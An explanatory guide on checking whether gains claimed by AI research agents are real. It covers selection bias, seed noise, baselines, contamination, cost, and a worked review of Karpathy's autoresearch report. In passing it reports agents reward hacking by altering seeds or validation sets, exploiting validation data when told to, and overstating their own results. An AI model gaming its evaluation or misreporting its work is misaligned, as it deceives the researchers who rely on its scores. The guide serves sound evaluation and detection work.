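Rerunning the winning recipe with new seeds can't show whether it only suits the particular examples in the validation set, because every seed is scored on those same examples. To check that, the practitioner needs a final test set that neither the agent nor the selection rule has used.

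Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. When they used only 16 examples to choose between rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 examples not used for choosing. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

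One recommended test is to score the first and last versions on examples never used for selection. Doing this with 64 examples removed the selection bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points, so a small test set can't confirm a small gain.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found much less to worry about. They let Claude agents improve models on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, then summarised each winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A new agent given only the prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the first agent's code, largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can't carry much information about individual validation examples, so most of the gains must have come from strategies that work in general.

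The two results are compatible because the validation sets differed so much in size. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples per task, or 5 million tokens for language modelling. Most experiments that train small language models also use large validation sets, so a lucky seed is probably the greater danger there. An agent that scores itself on a few dozen examples faces the same risk as Hu and Tang's models.

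A practitioner can also limit what the agent learns from the validation set. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each model had beaten the best so far, and it did at least as well as with exact scores. This kind of feedback also allows a guarantee. If there are *N* possible sequences of answers leading to a given winner, and *n* validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the winner's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most:

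√(ln(2*N* ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

With 50 attempts, the seventh improvement could have come about in about 14 million ways. Allowing for all seven improvements, the error on 5,000 examples is at most 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is a worst case, and the typical error is much smaller.

Strict tests also reject some real gains. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents look for predictable patterns in simulated financial returns. The agents too often reported patterns in data that had none. In samples with normally distributed noise, a standard statistical test on held-out data kept these false alarms to 5% or less, but it detected only 25–28% of the weak patterns that were real. A gain that fails a strict test may therefore be real but too small to detect with the number of runs used.

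### Does the number measure the right thing?

A gain can be far larger than the noise and still be misleading, most commonly because the baseline is weak. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the starting instruction was a single sentence. On one task, 75–100% of the first rewrites improved on it, but after the first round only 4–39% of rewrites across all the settings were improvements. Someone who saw only the total gain would greatly overestimate how well the models improved instructions.

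A reader can check a baseline by looking for the best published result under the same conditions and asking whether anyone tuned the old method as thoroughly as the new one. If the agent had 500 attempts and nobody tuned the baseline, the fair comparison is with 500 attempts by random search or another AutoML method.

A larger model or a longer search will often win just because it uses more compute, which is harder to notice when a report gives only final scores. Prime Intellect let readers compare the 18 models it tested at the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three, so their lead doesn't depend on which of these measures is used.

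A reported gain may also come from reward hacking. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions two simple forms, changing the seed and narrowing the validation set. A reader with the code can compare the first and last versions and look for changes to the data, the scoring, the timer or the stopping rule. It is safer to prevent such changes from affecting the score. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that replaces the agent's loss function and validation data with its own when the program runs. This also rules out legitimate new loss functions, which they considered an acceptable trade-off.

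These protections don't deal with noise. In a search of about 900 programs, Jin and colleagues found one that trained in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the record. Its reported loss of 3.280 only just meets the target and would fail Prime Intellect's stricter test, as would the record's loss of 3.2797.

If the code is too long to read, a reader can test for hacking with the short-prompt method of Bertran and colleagues, in which a new agent tries to reproduce the gain from a short description. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 saved models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. The new agent could not reproduce these false gains, so the test caught every exploiting model. It also wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

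An agent's own assessment can't replace an independent evaluation. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a $15.37 Claude Code run in which the agent reported a strong validation score for its model. When the researchers ran the model in their own evaluation, only one of 900 simulations was valid.

### METR's four cautions

A gain that passes these checks is probably real for the task at hand. In its analysis of the nanoGPT speedrun, METR gives four reasons to be careful about drawing wider conclusions from such a gain.

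One possible problem is contamination, where the model saw the winning idea in training, either in the contest's public code or in a paper. Starting the agent from the latest record largely removes the risk from the code, because nobody has published the next step yet. The risk from papers is harder to remove, but a reader can search for the method under other names and compare its date with the model's training cutoff. A faster recipe is still faster if the idea came from the training data, so contamination matters only if someone claims that the agent came up with the idea itself.

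METR also warns of survivorship bias, since a list of records contains only the attempts that worked. The same is true of blog posts and social media. If 100 engineers each test a worthless change and accept any result that luck would produce one time in 20, about five will have an apparent gain to announce, and the other 95 will probably say nothing. A reader also needs to know how many searches the team ran, as well as how many experiments were in the successful one. METR could not find this out for the speedrun records that credit an AI system.

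A trick that helps a model with 124 million weights may do nothing for one with 100 billion. METR cites research that found the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow. Some speedrun ideas do carry over to large models. For example, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted the Muon optimizer. But even modest growth can change the best setting. According to nanochat's leaderboard document, a batch of about 500,000 tokens suited a 12-layer model, while a 26-layer model did better with a million. The best check is to measure the gain at three or more model sizes and see whether it shrinks.

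Finally, training a small language model is only one part of AI research, and nobody knows how a gain there combines with the rest. If training runs take up 40% of a project's time, cutting them by 11% shortens the project by 4.4%. The benefit could be larger if researchers use the saved time to run more experiments, or close to zero if the project is waiting for something else, such as new data. Two changes that each save 10% may also save much less than 20% together if both fix the same problem.

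### What did the gain cost?

An agent that finds an improvement may still be a poor way to find it. The full cost is:

GPU hours × price + model tokens × price + human hours × wage

Counts of GPU time and tokens should include failures, since rejected changes and crashed runs use GPU time and abandoned ideas use tokens. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents*, for example, reports 600 control trials separately from the 1,197 trials in its main runs, so a reader can count both.

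Human time is the easiest cost to forget and often the largest. Cerebras says its staff spent more time fixing permission problems in the agents' sandbox than running experiments. The agent couldn't detect the GPU, the package manager failed, and someone had to supply a password key by hand. Cerebras's comparison of two models on Karpathy's training task used 12 hours on one H100, which comes to about $36 at the price of roughly $3 an hour given in nanochat's README. A single hour of debugging costs about four times as much at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled work.

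### Levels of evidence

How many of these checks a reader can make depends on what the practitioner has published.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | What the person claims | Everything else |
| Released code | That the recipe exists and what it changes | How many attempts failed, and who had the ideas |
| Full logs | How the search went, including failures and human help | Whether the result holds on other seeds, data or hardware |
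| Outsider's rerun | That the gain doesn't depend on the original team | Whether the agent would succeed again |
| Preregistered trial | How the agent compares with an alternative, under rules fixed in advance | Whether the result applies to other tasks and newer models |

Evidence lower in the table is usually stronger, but it doesn't replace the evidence above it. For example, an outsider can confirm that a recipe trains faster but still needs the logs to find out who designed it.

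Released code is most useful when someone runs it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes agents that tested papers' claims by running the researchers' original code. One paper, on a statistical method called MMD-FUSE, stated a temperature setting that its released code did not use. The project recorded this mismatch as inconclusive because it had set no rule in advance for handling one. Such a mismatch may or may not affect the result.

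In a preregistered trial, researchers write down the hypothesis, metric, number of runs and rule for success before they start, so they can't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. A trial of an agent should also compare it with an alternative, such as an AutoML program or a person with the same budget. Hu and Tang preregistered their main study, and some of their expectations turned out to be wrong. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on one task but not on another, and the study's more careful rules for accepting changes did no better over a whole run than keeping every improvement.

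The system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* records a prediction and the outcome for each experiment on a card that can't be altered. A reader can then see whether the agent expected a result or explained it afterwards.

### Checking Karpathy's report

Karpathy's autoresearch report is a good case for these checks because it combines strong and weak evidence. Karpathy claims that about 20 changes cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and that an agent found these changes by itself in about 700 experiments.

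| What is available | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's statement about the search | That he reports 700 experiments and 20 improvements | Whether the counts are right, or what failed |
| Final code and launch command | Exactly which recipe to test | Which of the changes matter, or how the agent found them |
| Seven scores for the old recipe and the average of five for the new | That the gain is larger than the variation between runs | Whether it holds for other seeds and data orders |
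| Public version of autoresearch | How such a search works | What the private version did |

The gain easily passes the noise check. The seven scores of the old recipe on CORE, the average over 22 tests, have a mean of 0.2571 and a standard deviation of 0.0052. The new recipe averaged 0.2690 over five runs. If its scores vary as much as the old ones, the standard error of the difference is:

0.0052 × √(1/7 + 1/5) ≈ 0.0031

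The difference of 0.0119 is almost four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Selection bias is not a serious problem either, because the agent chose its changes on a 12-layer model and Karpathy tested them on new 24-layer models.

However, the repeated runs seem to have used the same seed and data order, since Karpathy ran the same command each time and attributes the spread in results to training that is "mildly non-deterministic". He also found that the default data order was an unlucky one. Both recipes presumably used it, so the comparison is fair, but some of the gain could depend on that order. A few runs with shuffled data would show whether it does.

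The metric is sound. Both times are for the same kind of machine, and the new model also had a slightly lower validation loss. If the agent minimised validation loss, as the public version does, CORE was a separate test it was not optimising for. The baseline is also reasonable, since it included three earlier improvements. But Karpathy reports no AutoML search with the same budget, so we can't tell from this result whether a language model was needed.

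The evidence for the search itself is much weaker. The leaderboard document attributes all the changes to "fully autonomous 'research'" by a private version of autoresearch, but includes no log of the experiments or of any human help. Fortune and freeCodeCamp give the same counts, but they don't independently confirm them, because the figures ultimately come from Karpathy.

The amount of compute used is also unknown. At the public version's rate of 12 experiments an hour, one GPU would complete 576 in two days. Karpathy's agent ran about 700, so it probably used more than one GPU or shorter runs, or many of its experiments ended early.

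The faster recipe is therefore supported by released code and its author's own repeat runs, while the autonomous search is supported only by a statement. An outsider could raise the first claim to the next level by running each recipe five times, which would cost about $460 at $24 an hour for eight H100s. Retraining would not provide evidence for the second claim, which would need the original logs or a new search.

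### What should a practitioner publish?

A report that lets readers make these checks needs at least the following:

- the metric, the baseline, the hardware and the time limit for each run
- the number of experiments tried, kept and crashed, and the number of separate searches
- every score of the starting and final recipes on at least three fresh seeds
- one final score for each recipe on data that played no part in the search
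- the starting code, the final code and the scoring script
- the agent's model, version and instructions
- a list of human interventions, with times
- total GPU hours, token costs and a rough estimate of human hours

A report should include the full experiment log if possible, along with the reasons for leaving anything out. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* sets a good example by explaining why it excluded four of its 144 runs.

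This takes less work than many engineers will expect, even for a blog post about a weekend project, because most of the items already exist when the run ends. Autoresearch keeps a table with the code version, score, memory use and outcome of every experiment, and publishing it takes minutes. In a search with five-minute experiments, a night has room for about 100, and three fresh runs each of the starting and final recipes take half an hour. Three runs of each can only confirm gains of more than about 1.6 times the seed noise. Eight of each would take 80 minutes and could confirm gains as small as the seed noise.

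Small informal projects already rerun results before accepting them. vineeth98, who runs a hobby leaderboard for fine-tuning a small model to solve school mathematics problems, repeats each record run three times with fresh seeds on identical hardware. The best time fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds in three days, so three reruns at that speed take about five minutes of training. Pruning can also take a small share of the runs, about 5% in Prime Intellect's May project.

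The objection is much stronger for long searches. Fable 5's speedrun took 8.7 days on eight H200s, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, and few people could afford to repeat it to see whether the agent would succeed again. Whoever reports such a search can still rerun the final recipe and state that it came from a single search. Companies that can't release their code can publish the counts and the individual scores. An engineer who just wants to share an interesting night's work can skip the extra runs, as long as the post says that nobody has repeated the result.
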